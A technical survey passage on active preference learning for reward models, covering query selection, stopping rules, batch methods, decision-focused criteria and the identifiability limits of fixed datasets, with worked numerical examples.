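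This argument compares greedy selection only with the best list fixed in advance. A method that adapts to the answers can do much better than such a list, since ten adaptive cuts provide 10 bits about the 1,024 positions and ten fixed cuts provide at most 3.5. To cover adaptive methods, Golovin and Krause require a stronger property, adaptive submodularity, under which no answer can raise the expected value of a remaining question. The earlier example of a learner with 90% confidence shows that information gain can violate this condition when answers are noisy.

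Greedy selection does have a performance guarantee when answers are noise-free. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, note that information gain and volume removal choose the same questions in this case. They cite a proof that the expected number of questions is at most ln(1/p) + 1 times the optimum, where p is the prior probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,024 equally likely positions, this bound is 79 questions, although greedy selection needs only ten. The guarantee therefore rules out very poor performance, but it is a poor estimate of how many questions greedy selection will need.

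With noise, greedy selection can fail badly, especially if the goal is to learn only part of the answer. Suppose the goal is to learn whether two weights have the same sign, and all four combinations of signs are equally likely. Learning the sign of one weight gives no information about whether the signs match, so a greedy learner would score both questions at zero, even though the two answers together determine the result. Golovin and colleagues construct cases with n hypotheses where greedy information gain needs on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimum.

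Their remedy is to link any two hypotheses that imply different conclusions, then choose the question expected to break the most links, weighted by probability. In the example of the two signs, either question breaks three of the four links, so neither question scores zero any longer. *Sequential Information Maximization* (Chen, Hassani and colleagues, 2015) proves a guarantee for greedy information gain itself, but the guarantee depends on a separability condition on the noise. If separability is too low, the greedy learner can fail to select informative questions.

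Diminishing returns also reduce computation. If scores can only fall, a pair's old score is an upper bound on its new one, so the learner can skip rescoring any pair whose old score is below the best new score found so far. Golovin and Krause measured speedups of roughly 4 to 40 times from this shortcut on two sensor problems. With information gain, a surprising answer can raise a pair's score, so the shortcut may occasionally miss the best pair.

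### When to stop asking

If each answer adds less information than the one before, at some point the next question isn't worth the person's time. Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, in the same units as information, and choose the question with the largest expected gain minus penalty. The learner stops when every question's penalty is larger than its expected gain.

Their proof that this is optimal considers any longer series of questions. The total information from the series is the sum of what each question adds after the ones before it. By submodularity, each question adds no more on average than it would if the learner asked it now. Every question available now costs more than it would add, so the series has a negative net value. Conversely, if some question has a net value of zero or more, asking it does no harm on average.

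The first half of the proof works for a series fixed in advance, but not if the learner can decide after each answer whether to continue. For example, suppose the earlier learner with 90% confidence faces a penalty of 0.2 bits per question. The next question is worth 0.19 bits, so under the rule the learner stops. The learner could instead ask once and repeat the question only if the answer contradicts the favoured hypothesis. The first question loses about 0.01 bits after the penalty. There is a 20% chance of a contradiction, which would make the repeat worth 0.47 bits, or 0.27 after the penalty. This plan gains about 0.04 bits on average, so a learner following the rule stops slightly too early.

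In simulations with 100 test users per task, the rule stopped close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Pairs that differed mainly in one feature had a lower cost, on the theory that they are easier to interpret. The researchers had set the overall level of cost using other simulated users, so that questioning would end roughly when the learned weights stopped improving. The tests therefore support the rule's timing once there is a sensible cost, but they don't show how many bits a minute of someone's attention is worth.

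### Choosing a batch

Choosing questions in batches shortens the person's wait and lets several people answer at once, but it makes redundant questions harder to avoid. In the 1,024-position example, the ten cuts with the highest individual scores are the ten closest to the middle. Each carries more than 0.999 bits alone, but together they carry only 1.09 bits, because the answers nearly always show only which half the position is in.

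Ten evenly spaced cuts together provide 3.5 bits, although most of them score lower individually. They divide the range into eleven parts, so three such batches find the exact position with at most 28 questions. This takes up to 18 more questions than asking one at a time, but the learner updates three times instead of ten.

The same clustering occurs with trajectories, because small changes to a pair barely affect its score. Biyik and colleagues start with 500,000 random pairs and keep the 200 with the highest information gain. Finding the best ten of these exactly would mean checking about 2 × 10¹⁶ combinations, so they compare several shortcuts. The crudest takes the ten pairs with the highest scores. Another groups similar pairs into ten clusters and takes the most central pair from each. A variant does the same but considers only pairs on the outer boundary of the set. Successive elimination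 repeatedly finds the two most similar pairs and discards the one with the lower score, until ten are left.

Their main method uses a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets that favours variety. It defines the similarity of two pairs with feature differences xᵢ and xⱼ as

S = exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ sets how close two pairs must be to count as similar. If their information gains are qᵢ and qⱼ, the score of the two together is, in the simplest version,

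qᵢ²qⱼ²(1 − S²)

This is the determinant of a two-by-two matrix, and larger batches use larger matrices. Two pairs with a similarity of 0.99 keep only 2% of the score they would have if they were completely dissimilar, while a similarity of 0.5 leaves 75%. Finding the highest-scoring batch is also too slow, so the method adds one pair at a time, choosing the one that raises the determinant most.

Joint information gain has a similar form. Take the Gaussian approximation from earlier and apply it to two pairs whose answers are equally predictable. If each reward gap has posterior variance v and the correlation between the gaps is ρ, the two answers together provide

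½ log₂((1 + av)² − (ρav)²)

bits, where a = p(1 − p). A strong correlation lowers the total, just as a high similarity does. The two formulas disagree about a pair shown in reverse order, which changes x to −x. The correlation becomes −1, so the information formula treats the reversed pair as a duplicate. The distance between x and −x is large, however, so the published similarity measure treats it as a new question.

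Biyik and colleagues tested these methods on five simulated tasks, with 100 random reward functions per task and simulated people who made no mistakes. Each run used six batches of ten questions, or nine for a lunar lander task. They mainly measured how closely the learned weights aligned with the true ones over the whole run. The determinantal method was significantly better than all the others on four tasks, and successive elimination was best on the lunar lander. Choosing the ten highest-scoring questions performed worst overall, as expected from the redundancy argument.

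Batch methods took about 3 to 4 seconds per question, compared with 36 to 146 seconds for a learner that constructed each question individually. Batching may not account for most of this difference, because the slower learner searched over continuous trajectories while the batch methods chose from a ready-made pool. The continuous search also failed to find good questions on two tasks, so the experiments don't isolate how much learning suffers when the posterior is updated less often.

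Theory gives little guidance on which batch method to use. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* proves that a batch learner can remove at least a fraction 1 − ε of the volume that the best adaptive strategy removes, using at most b·ln(1/ε) times as many questions, where b is the batch size. In the proof, the single best question is always in the batch and the other b − 1 are treated as worthless. With batches of ten, the bound is 30 times as many questions to remove 95% as much volume. The same guarantee covers both successive elimination and taking the top scores, even though they performed very differently.

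Objectives that satisfy adaptive submodularity have better guarantees. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) proves that a learner can come close to the 63% guarantee in a number of rounds that grows only like log n × log k, where n is the number of available questions and k the number it asks. Noisy information gain doesn't satisfy adaptive submodularity in general, so the result is only suggestive for preference learning. Biyik and colleagues propose a simpler improvement, starting with small batches and enlarging them as learning goes on. Early answers change the posterior most, so the learner should use those before choosing its next questions.

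## Information about the reward and information that changes decisions

The selection rules so far measure uncertainty about the reward function as a whole, but people rarely want a reward function for its own sake. A researcher who studies what drivers value may want to know the weights. A company that uses a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer needs only the sign of the difference in reward. For planning a car's route, any reward function that ranks the right plan first is enough. As *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) points out, good and even optimal decisions don't require complete knowledge of what someone values.

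### A question that changes no decision

Suppose a car is learning how to overtake. Each extra unit of speed is known to be worth 1 to the passenger. A unit of distance from the other car could be worth 1 or 5, and the passenger could prefer the left lane by 1 or the right lane by 1. All four combinations are equally likely. The car can use either lane and can pass close or wide. Passing wide adds one unit of distance and reduces speed by half a unit.

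The learner can ask one of two questions. The distance question compares two trajectories in the same lane, one of which keeps one more unit of distance but is three units slower. The reward gap between them is either 5 − 3 = 2 or 1 − 3 = −2, so the answer provides 0.47 bits of information. The lane question compares two trajectories that differ only in lane. The reward gap between them is either 1 or −1, so the answer provides 0.16 bits.

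Selecting by information gain therefore means asking the distance question, even though only the lane question can change the plan. Passing wide is better by 0.5 if distance is worth 1 and by 4.5 if it is worth 5, so the car should pass wide in both cases.

The distance question does help the learner predict preferences. Its chance of naming the trajectory the passenger prefers rises from 50% to 88%, both for that pair and for any other pair in the same lane that trades one unit of distance for between one and five units of speed.

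### The value of information for a decision

The expected value of information (EVOI) measures how much better the decision will be after an answer. Write P for the current posterior and P_y for the posterior after answer y. *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation* (2019) defines

EU*(P) = the expected reward of the best plan under P

EVOI(q) = Σ P(y | q) EU*(P_y) − EU*(P)

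where the sum runs over the possible answers to question q. Before the lane question, the car has a 50% chance of using the preferred lane, which is worth 1 more than the other. Afterwards it follows the answer and has a 73% chance, so the question has an EVOI of 0.23. The distance question has an EVOI of zero, because the same plan stays on top after either answer.

EVOI is in units of reward, while information gain is in bits. *Preference Elicitation with Soft Attributes in Interactive Recommendation* (2023) considers both for a system that recommends products and suggests stopping once the EVOI of a question falls below the cost of asking it. This rule is easier to apply than a penalty in bits, although someone still has to decide how much reward a minute of the user's time is worth.

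Finding the question with the highest EVOI usually takes too much computation. Viappiani and Boutilier (2010) simplify the search for questions that ask someone to pick a favourite from a set. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* shows that, under very general assumptions, the best set to ask about is also the best set to recommend, which is the set where the person's favourite item has the highest expected reward.

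Suppose a person compares two items, A and B, and always picks the better one. Let A′ be the best recommendation after they pick A, and B′ the best after they pick B. If the learner offers A′ and B′ without asking about A and B first, the person can take the better of the two, so on average they do at least as well as they would have done with the question and a single recommendation. Asking about a pair and then recommending one item therefore cannot do better on average than offering the best pair.

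Noise can weaken this result. In the plate-reaching example, with ideal speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second, the best pair to offer is 2.5 and 7.5. With Bradley-Terry noise, asking about that pair has an EVOI of 1.16, compared with 1.17 for asking about 0 and 10. The difference hardly matters, and both queries are far better than asking about 4.9 and 5.1, which has an EVOI of 0.02.

A more serious weakness, which *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) notes, is that EVOI can overlook questions that are valuable only together, as in the earlier example of the two signs. Suppose the car assigns a 95% probability to the passenger preferring the left lane. One answer in favour of the right lane lowers this to 87%, so the car stays left whatever the answer and the EVOI is zero. Three such answers in a row would change the plan, but a learner that follows EVOI never asks the first question.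 That question still has an information gain of 0.03 bits.

### Asking about plausibly optimal policies

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) keeps information gain but applies it to the choice between policies.

1. Sample reward functions from the posterior and find the best policy for each one. These are the plausibly optimal policies.
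2. Take the two policies whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question whose answer carries the most information about that difference.

In the overtaking example, every sampled reward function favours passing wide, so the candidate policies differ only in lane. The distance question gives 0 bits of information about the difference between them, and the lane question gives 0.16. Even at 95% confidence in the left lane, the lane question still gives 0.03 bits, so the method avoids the premature stop that EVOI can cause.

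With a linear reward and the Gaussian approximation from earlier, the information about the difference between the two policies is roughly

−½ log₂(1 − ρ²av / (1 + av))

where a = p(1 − p), v is the posterior variance of the pair's reward gap, and ρ is the correlation between that gap and the difference between the policies. If ρ is 1, this equals the ordinary information gain. If ρ is 0, the answer has no bearing on the choice of policy.

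Lindner and colleagues report that their method needs fewer queries to learn a good policy and works with several types of feedback. They say its main practical limitation is computation, since the learner must repeatedly find good policies for sampled reward functions. In complex environments, their approximations increased the running time by only a constant factor.

An earlier rule by Wilde, Kulić and Smith has a similar aim. Like the disagreement method in *APReL*, it asks about the best trajectories under two plausible reward functions. It picks the pair of reward functions for which acting on one would lose the most reward if the other were true. In the overtaking example, two reward functions that differ only in the value of distance lead to the same plan, so confusing them loses no reward. According to *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, this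 rule finds the best trajectory faster than information gain does, but it depends on being able to optimise a trajectory for any reward function.

### Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, who wrote that last paper, propose a rule that doesn't have to solve for the best policy. The designer supplies an alignment metric f(w, w′), which says how similar two reward functions are for the purpose at hand. The learner then picks the question after which two random draws from the posterior should be most similar on average. The score of question Q is

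Σ E[P(q | Q, w) P(q | Q, w′) f(w, w′)] / E[P(q | Q, w)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers q, and w and w′ are independent draws from the current posterior. As with information gain, the learner can compute this from samples of the current posterior alone.

Suppose f is 1 if two reward functions have the same best plan and 0 otherwise. In the overtaking example, two draws have the same best plan 50% of the time before any question is asked. That chance stays at 50% after the distance question but rises to 61% after the lane question. If f is 1 only when the two reward functions are identical, the chance of a match rises from 25% to 40% after the distance question or 30% after the lane question, so the distance question scores higher. Ellis and colleagues also prove that information gain is a special case of their rule, with the log posterior probability of w as f.

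Three metrics have been tested for comparing two reward functions. One measures how well each function predicts the comparison outcomes the other would produce. Another, EPIC distance, is unaffected by certain changes to a reward function that leave the best policy the same. The last, ρ-projection, compares how the two functions rank a set of trajectories. The comparisons or trajectories used in the metric should come from the setting where the reward will be used, even if the queries come from another setting.

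The experiments all involve such a move, with simulated people whose answers matched their true preferences about 95% of the time:

- In a synthetic task with 15 features, ten of the features were normally distributed during questioning but always close to −1 or 1 in the target setting.
- In a simulated feeding task, the learner asked about the movements of one robot arm, a Sawyer, to learn where a patient wanted the spoon. The reward then had to work for a different arm, a Jaco.
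- In a text task, the learner asked about comments from a Reddit forum on veterinary questions and had to judge comments from a philosophy forum. The reward was a weighted sum of scores for tone, readability and relevance, with 50 random sets of weights.

The new rule beat information gain on every metric in all three tasks, by up to 85%. In the synthetic task, each version of the rule did best on its own metric. In the text task, the version based on predicted comparisons also did best on the ρ-projection metric. This result may be a side effect of choosing questions greedily.

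These results strongly favor the new rule over information gain, but they don't include a random baseline. The new rule is also given a description of the target setting, which information gain doesn't use.

### When a preference is already settled

If the goal is to predict which item people prefer, the learner can ignore the size of a reward gap once it knows the sign. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Nearly Optimal Active Preference Learning and Its Application to LLM Alignment*, later retitled *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that standard experimental design methods do not account for this. These methods choose questions using M, the total Fisher information of the answers. D-optimal design maximises the determinant of M, which shrinks the volume of plausible weights. G-optimal design minimises the largest value of xᵀM⁻¹x over all pairs, which narrows the widest confidence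 interval for a reward gap.

More labels may not be useful even when the interval for the reward difference between A and B is wide. If it runs from 1 to 5, the person almost certainly prefers A, and narrowing it won't change the prediction. An interval from −0.2 to 0.4 is much narrower, but the person could still prefer either option.

In their notation, z is the feature difference of a pair, θ̂ is the current estimate of the weights, and D(z) is the distance from the estimated reward gap to either end of its confidence interval. Their greedy rule asks about the pair with the largest

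D(z) − |θ̂ᵀz|

This is how far the interval has to shrink before it no longer includes zero. The table applies the rule to four pairs.

| Pair | Estimated gap | D(z) | Interval | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | −1.0 |
| 2 | −1.0 | 1.8 | −2.8 to 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.6 to 1.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 to 0.4 | 0.2 |

A rule based on width alone picks pair 1, which needs no more labels. Uncertainty sampling picks pair 4 because its estimated gap is closest to zero. Zhao and Jun pick pair 2.

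### How many labels the rule saves

Zhao and Jun compare their rule with a width-based one on a case with d pairs, each testing a different weight. All the weights are 1 except the last, which is a small ε. The last pair is therefore nearly a tie, and finding its sign takes about 1/ε² answers. The width-based rule selects every pair roughly equally often, so its total grows like d/ε². The new rule drops each easy pair once its sign is clear, so its total grows like d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, d/ε² is 10,000 and d + 1/ε² is 200. Information gain would also spread its questions almost evenly here, because it counts precision equally for every weight.

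These figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they aren't actual label counts. A second theorem gives a better idea of the scale. It says that any method that gets every sign right with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least

log(1 / 2.4δ) · min over λ, max over θ of 1 / Σ λᵢKLᵢ(θ)

labels. Here λᵢ is the share of questions about pair i, θ is any weight vector that reverses at least one preference, and KLᵢ(θ) is the average evidence against θ from one answer about pair i. The learner has to rule out every such θ, so the best shares are those that make the hardest one as easy as possible to rule out.

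For 100 pairs, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this minimum is about 3,600 labels. That is still nearly 50 times fewer than the roughly 170,000 needed with equal shares, but no method could finish with 200 labels.

Zhao and Jun also have a more elaborate algorithm with a guarantee for any set of pairs. It works in rounds, drops pairs whose signs are clear and plans the next questions around the rest. At the end, it has to ask all of its questions again, because its confidence intervals are valid only if earlier answers didn't influence the choice of questions. The main term in its guarantee is

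ρ* = min over λ, max over z of zᵀH⁻¹z / (zᵀθ*)²

where θ* is the true weight vector and H is the Fisher information per question under the shares λ. This is the variance of the estimated gap divided by the square of the true gap, for the hardest pair. The min-max part of the lower bound is at least 8κρ*, where κ is the value of p(1 − p) at the largest reward gap. The factor 8κ is 1.6 if that gap is 1, but only 0.14 if it is 4.

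So the algorithm is nearly optimal only in its main term. The guarantee also has terms that grow at least as fast as d², however easy the pairs are. In the example with 100 pairs, these terms are more than 10,000 times as large as ρ*. Zhao and Jun describe their guarantee as the first for this problem that depends on how hard the particular pairs are. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* has an earlier bound of this type for a related problem. Its number of queries grows like d²/Δ², where Δ measures how far apart the best options are.

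### Near-ties and decisions

In the 100-pair example, the best division of labels gives each easy pair about 19 and the near-tie about 1,700. Almost half of the labels go to a pair where choosing the worse item loses only 0.1 in reward. This division makes sense if every wrong prediction counts equally, but EVOI would give the near-tie a low priority because it weights each mistake by the reward lost.

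In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) measure the reward lost when a language model follows what it has learned. They prove that, in a standard setting, no method can make this loss shrink faster than d/√T, where T is the number of answers. Their method asks about the prompts with the most uncertainty. Zhao and Jun object that such a measure ignores most of the ranking. A reward model that correctly picks the best of three responses can still put the other two in the wrong order. This matters if the reward model has to grade mediocre responses during training, but not if it only picks the best response at the end.

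### Tests on real preferences

Zhao and Jun tested the greedy rule on Anthropic's helpful and harmless dataset, a collection of human comparisons of chatbot responses. They used a frozen language model, Gemma 2, to turn the text into features, and trained only a linear reward on those features. The learner requested labels in batches of 50, and they averaged the results over 50 random splits of the data into training and test pairs.

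The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than all five alternatives: random choice, uncertainty sampling, D-optimal design, the width-based rule of Das and colleagues, and selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first one whose preference isn't yet clear. D-optimal design did well early on but improved slowly after that, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up by the end. This fits the formula, which combines a term for width with a term for closeness to zero. Zhao and Jun say that D-optimal design fell behind because it ignores the labels, but the version they describe uses the labels through the estimated weights in p(1 − p).

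A second test comes closer to measuring decisions. For each of 1,000 new prompts, another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote eight responses, and each learned reward function picked its favourite. Two larger reward models then scored the picks. The measure of success was

100 × (new rule − alternative) / (alternative − random response)

If a random response scores 0, the alternative's pick scores 1.0 and the new rule's pick scores 1.1, the improvement is 10%. On average, the new rule did better than all five alternatives at all three label budgets, with both judges. The lead was largest over selective sampling and smaller over D-optimal design, and some of the confidence intervals included zero. The evidence for better decisions is therefore weaker than the evidence for better predictions. Both judges were models, so the test doesn't show that people would prefer the chosen responses.

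The round-based algorithm was tested only on synthetic data, with 100 pairs and 15 features. Sixty pairs had reward gaps between 0.61 and 1. The other 40 had gaps of about 0.045 to 0.09, and their feature differences nearly all pointed along the same line. The sign of a pair's gap counted as settled when the estimated gap was larger than its uncertainty. A practical version of the algorithm, which reused all its labels, settled more signs than any of the alternatives at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. This measure favours the algorithm because it matches what the algorithm aims for.

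Uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other method in this test. Its questions were about the 40 near-ties and gave little information about the other directions, so many easy pairs kept wide intervals. A rule that targets near-ties therefore also needs to take interval width into account.

### When nobody knows how the reward will be used

The main argument for learning the parameters is that people may later use the reward function for something else. If the learner knows all the weights, it can make any decision that depends on them. Lindner and colleagues accept part of this argument. They designed their method to find a good policy in one environment and say it may not be the best way to learn a reward model that generalises.

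In the overtaking example, a learner that considers only the current plan never selects the distance question. If the car later has to choose between the two trajectories in that question, it can only guess. A learner that selects questions by information gain usually picks the distance question twice and then the lane question, because each repeated answer adds less information. This takes a little longer but provides information about both distance and lane preferences.

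That delay is small only because the example has two unknowns. A reward model for language has far more, and many of them may hardly affect how it ranks the responses it will judge. Ellis and colleagues also point out that information gain gives equal importance to a weight that matters for a few trajectories and one that matters for nearly all of them.

A learner can often do better with a rough idea of the likely uses. Suppose the car will certainly have to choose a lane, and may also have to choose between the two trajectories in the distance question. The answer to the lane question improves the lane choice by 0.23 on average, and the answer to the distance question improves the trajectory choice by 0.76 on average if the car faces it. The distance question is then the better one to ask first if the chance of facing the trajectory choice is above about 30%. Lindner and colleagues suggest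 extending their method in this direction, by looking for a reward model that leads to good policies across a distribution of environments.

The experiments partly support this approach. In tests by Ellis and colleagues, information gain did worse than a rule aimed at the new setting, so learning the parameters is not always the best preparation for a change of setting. But their rule was aimed at the right setting each time, and they did not test what happens when the designer expects the wrong one, where the argument for learning the parameters is strongest.

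## What a fixed dataset puts out of reach

The learner has to start from the available data, which was often collected for another purpose. "Initial dataset" can mean three different things, and each limits later queries differently.

One kind of fixed dataset is a pool of unlabelled behaviour. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, search an agent's logs for two short segments worth comparing and show them to a person. The agent never has to try risky behaviour to ask a question, and nobody has to build an accurate simulator, but every question has to be about behaviour already in the logs.

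Another is a first batch of labelled pairs. The learner can still query any pair, but the batch shapes its first estimate of the reward, which determines which pairs look informative. If the batch is small or lopsided, the learner may choose its queries badly.

Finally, the learner can ask about trajectories outside the pool if it has data for modelling the environment. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) use logs without preference labels to train a model that predicts what happens after each action. The learner simulates new trajectories with this model and asks a person to compare them, but the simulations are reliable only for situations that resemble the logs. According to their analysis, the number of comparisons the learner needs grows like 1/(ε − ε_T)², where ε is the loss of reward the user will accept and ε_T is the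 loss caused by errors in the environment model. If ε_T is half of ε, the learner needs four times as many comparisons as with a perfect model. If ε_T is three-quarters of ε, it needs 16 times as many.

### The ceiling on what answers can reveal

A pool limits what any learner can find out, even with unlimited answers. The argument has four steps.

1. Every query compares two items from the pool.
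2. The probability of each answer depends on the reward function only through the reward gap between the two items, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
3. Suppose two reward functions give the same gap for every pair in the pool. They then give the same probability to any series of answers, so no series can favour one over the other.
4. A selection rule has no access to the true reward function except through earlier answers. It decides which pairs the person compares, but it can't make the answers depend on anything other than the gaps.

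Any learner can therefore discover at most the reward gap for every pair in the pool. Random selection also reaches this limit, because the learner keeps returning to every pair until it has measured how often the person prefers each item. A better selection rule can only get the learner there faster, and a bad one may never get it there if it stops selecting some pairs.

The error bound that Pace and colleagues prove for queries from a pool has the same structure. Choosing uncertain pairs instead of random ones changes only a factor α, which is 1 for random choice and at most 1 for active choice. The terms that measure how well the data cover the best policy stay the same.

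Step 2 is the easiest to challenge. A person who can add a comment might mention something that doesn't appear in either trajectory. Response times don't help in the same way, at least in the psychological model described earlier, because they depend on the same reward gap.

Comparisons can reveal less if the person never makes mistakes. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that perfect answers reveal only the order of the items, because the size of the gaps between them has to be inferred from mistakes. For example, if a person ranks three outcomes as good, fair and bad, the ranking doesn't show whether they would give up a guaranteed fair outcome for an even chance of the good or bad one. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that in some environments,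 noiseless preferences never provide enough information to recover the best policies.

The same paper describes a limit that applies even with noisy answers. In tasks that end when the agent succeeds or fails, adding a constant to the reward for every step can change the best policy, for example from finishing quickly to delaying the end. The constant cancels when the two clips being compared have the same number of steps, so a pool of equally long clips can't show whether the person wants the agent to hurry.

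Skalse and colleagues prove that even when a pool contains every trajectory possible in an environment, unlimited noisy comparisons of those trajectories give no information about the reward for steps the agent could never reach. This is harmless as long as the agent stays in that environment. If it moves to one where it can reach very different states, its learned reward there will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to favour some explanations over others.

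### Why an unseen direction never changes

With a linear reward, we can work out exactly what happens to the part of the reward that the pool doesn't test. Suppose the prior over the weights is Gaussian, with mean zero and the same variance τ² in every direction (an isotropic prior). Let u be a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to every feature difference x in the pool, so u·x = 0. Split the weights into two parts:

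w = au + v

Here a = w·u is the component of the weights along u, and v is perpendicular to u. The reward gap for any pair in the pool is then

w·x = a(u·x) + v·x = v·x

The answers depend only on v. An isotropic Gaussian prior is the product of a prior for a and a prior for v, so after n answers the posterior is

p(a, v | y₁, …, yₙ) ∝ p(a) · [p(v) P(y₁ | v) ⋯ P(yₙ | v)]

The prior on a is the only factor that contains a, so the posterior for a is still Gaussian with mean zero and variance τ². This holds exactly for any number of answers, any amount of noise and any selection rule.

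Statisticians know the general version of this result well. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says there is "no Bayesian free lunch". A proper prior always makes the analysis possible, but if the data can't identify every parameter, they will leave the distributions of some quantities unchanged.

When items have many features, a fixed dataset often leaves directions in feature space that no comparison can inform, because the feature differences among N items span at most N − 1 directions. With 200 responses and 4,096 features from a language model's last layer, at least 3,897 directions keep their prior variance, however many comparisons people make.

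A feature that varies only slightly is almost as hard to learn about. If no two items differ by more than 0.1 on a feature, each answer adds at most ¼ × 0.1² = 0.0025 to the precision of its weight. Reducing the weight's standard deviation from 5 to 1 then takes at least 384 answers, 100 times as many as for a feature that differs by 1.

### A robot that has never spilled a drink

Suppose a robot delivers drinks, and the two features are its speed and the number of glasses it spills. The prior for each weight has mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The person's true weights are 1 for speed and −5 for each spilled glass. The pool contains logs of 10,000 deliveries, none with a spill, so the spill entry of every feature difference is zero. Enough comparisons will show that the weight on speed is close to 1, but the estimate of the weight on spills will still have mean 0 and standard deviation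 5, as in the prior.

The robot then finds a route that is three units faster but knocks over a glass. It estimates that this route is better by 3 and takes it, but the route is actually worse by 2. The robot would make the same mistake no matter which rule was used to choose its questions.

A more cautious robot could subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each route's score, as Pace and colleagues' learner does. With a penalty of one standard deviation, the fast route scores 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot keeps to the slower one. It still hasn't learned that spills are bad, and the penalty would also make it avoid an unfamiliar benefit.

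Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, ran a similar experiment in simulation. An agent had to reach a goal in one corner of a square and avoid a trap near the opposite corner. During training it started in the goal's corner, so it rarely went near the trap. A simulated user labelled each state the agent visited as good, unsafe or neutral. The reward models trained on these labels failed to recognise any unsafe states and wrongly extrapolated that continuing past the goal towards the trap was good. When the agent later started in the trap's corner, it failed 75% of the time.

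The researchers' own method constructs states to ask about, including ones the agent has never visited. It learned to recognise every unsafe state, and the agent avoided the trap. However, it needs a generative model that can produce the missing states. In another task, the training environment contained only the handwritten digits 5 to 9. The learner could ask about 0 to 4 because the researchers had trained the generative model on all ten digits.

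### How much selection can gain

If one of the 10,000 deliveries had included a spill, the choice of questions would have mattered a great deal. A random pair has a 1 in 5,000 chance of including that delivery, so 200 random questions have about a 4% chance. A learner that selects by information gain would ask about it early, because its uncertainty about spills would still be as large as at the start.

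The possible gain over random choice therefore depends on how unevenly value is spread across the pool. Suppose a share f of the pairs are worth 0.47 bits each and the rest are worth 0.007, the figures from earlier for reward gaps of 2 and 0.2 in either direction. A random question is worth the average of all pairs, so the best question beats it by a factor of

0.47 / (0.47f + 0.007(1 − f))

| Share of valuable pairs | Average value (bits) | Best pair compared with average |
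| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0.0075 | 63 times |
| 1% | 0.012 | 40 times |
| 10% | 0.053 | 8.8 times |
| 50% | 0.24 | 2.0 times |
| 100% | 0.47 | 1 time |

If half of the pairs are valuable, a perfect selection rule can at most double the value of a question. The gain can't exceed a factor of 67, the ratio between the two values, however rare the valuable pairs are.

These factors apply only if the learner can tell which pairs are valuable. If it picks a valuable pair half the time and an average one otherwise, the 40-fold advantage falls to about 21-fold.

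The factors also apply only to a single question, because they don't account for redundancy between questions, which can hurt random choice more than active choice. In the earlier example with 1,024 positions, value was spread evenly across the cuts at the start but became very uneven as learning went on.

### When the budget nears the size of the pool

The advantage shrinks as the learner labels more of the pool. Suppose the pool contains 10,000 pairs, of which 100 are worth 0.47 bits each and the rest 0.007 bits each. The table shows the total information if the learner asks about each pair at most once, again ignoring redundancy.

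| Labels | Best pairs first (bits) | Random pairs (bits) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 47 | 1.2 | 40 |
| 1,000 | 53 | 12 | 4.6 |
| 5,000 | 81 | 58 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 116 | 116 | 1 |

The active learner runs out of valuable pairs after 100 labels, and the random learner then starts to catch up. Once both have labelled the whole pool, they have the same data. An experiment that lets the learner label half of a small pool may therefore find little benefit from active selection, even if the selection rule is excellent.

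If the learner can repeat questions, its advantage lasts longer because it can return to the valuable pairs. A pool of separate items also contains far more pairs than anyone will label. With 500 items, however, the 499 reward gaps between one item and each of the others determine all the rest, so the learner can get close to the ceiling long before it has asked about every pair.

### How a first batch of labels can mislead

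Suppose the robot's pool does contain spills, but the first batch of labelled pairs doesn't. A learner that keeps only its best estimate will set the weight on spills to 0. If one delivery in a pair is three units faster but spills a glass, this learner predicts that the person will choose it 95% of the time, so uncertainty sampling gives the pair a low priority.

If a learner keeps the whole posterior, weights of −5 and +5 on spills both remain plausible. The same pair then carries about 0.57 bits, more than almost any question about speed. So a skewed first batch is easy to correct if the pool contains the missing behaviour and the posterior is accurate.

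A learner without an accurate picture of its uncertainty may never recover. Dasgupta's *Two faces of active learning* gives an example in which the data form four groups along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the items. The learner has to choose a cut-off that labels items to its left negative and items to its right positive. The first group is negative, the second and fourth are positive, and the third is negative in its left half and positive in its right half. The best cut-off lies between the first two groups and mislabels 2.5% of the items.

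If the first ten labels are drawn at random, there is about a 35% chance that they all come from the two large groups. When they do, the learner places its cut-off near the middle, inside the third group. If it always asks about the item closest to the cut-off, every later question is about the third group. It therefore never learns that the second group is positive, and its error stays at 5% even with infinitely many labels. Keeping every cut-off that is still plausible avoids this, because the second group's label stays uncertain until the learner asks about it. *Semi-supervised Active Regression* (2021) describes the same failure when the first labels come from a biased dataset.

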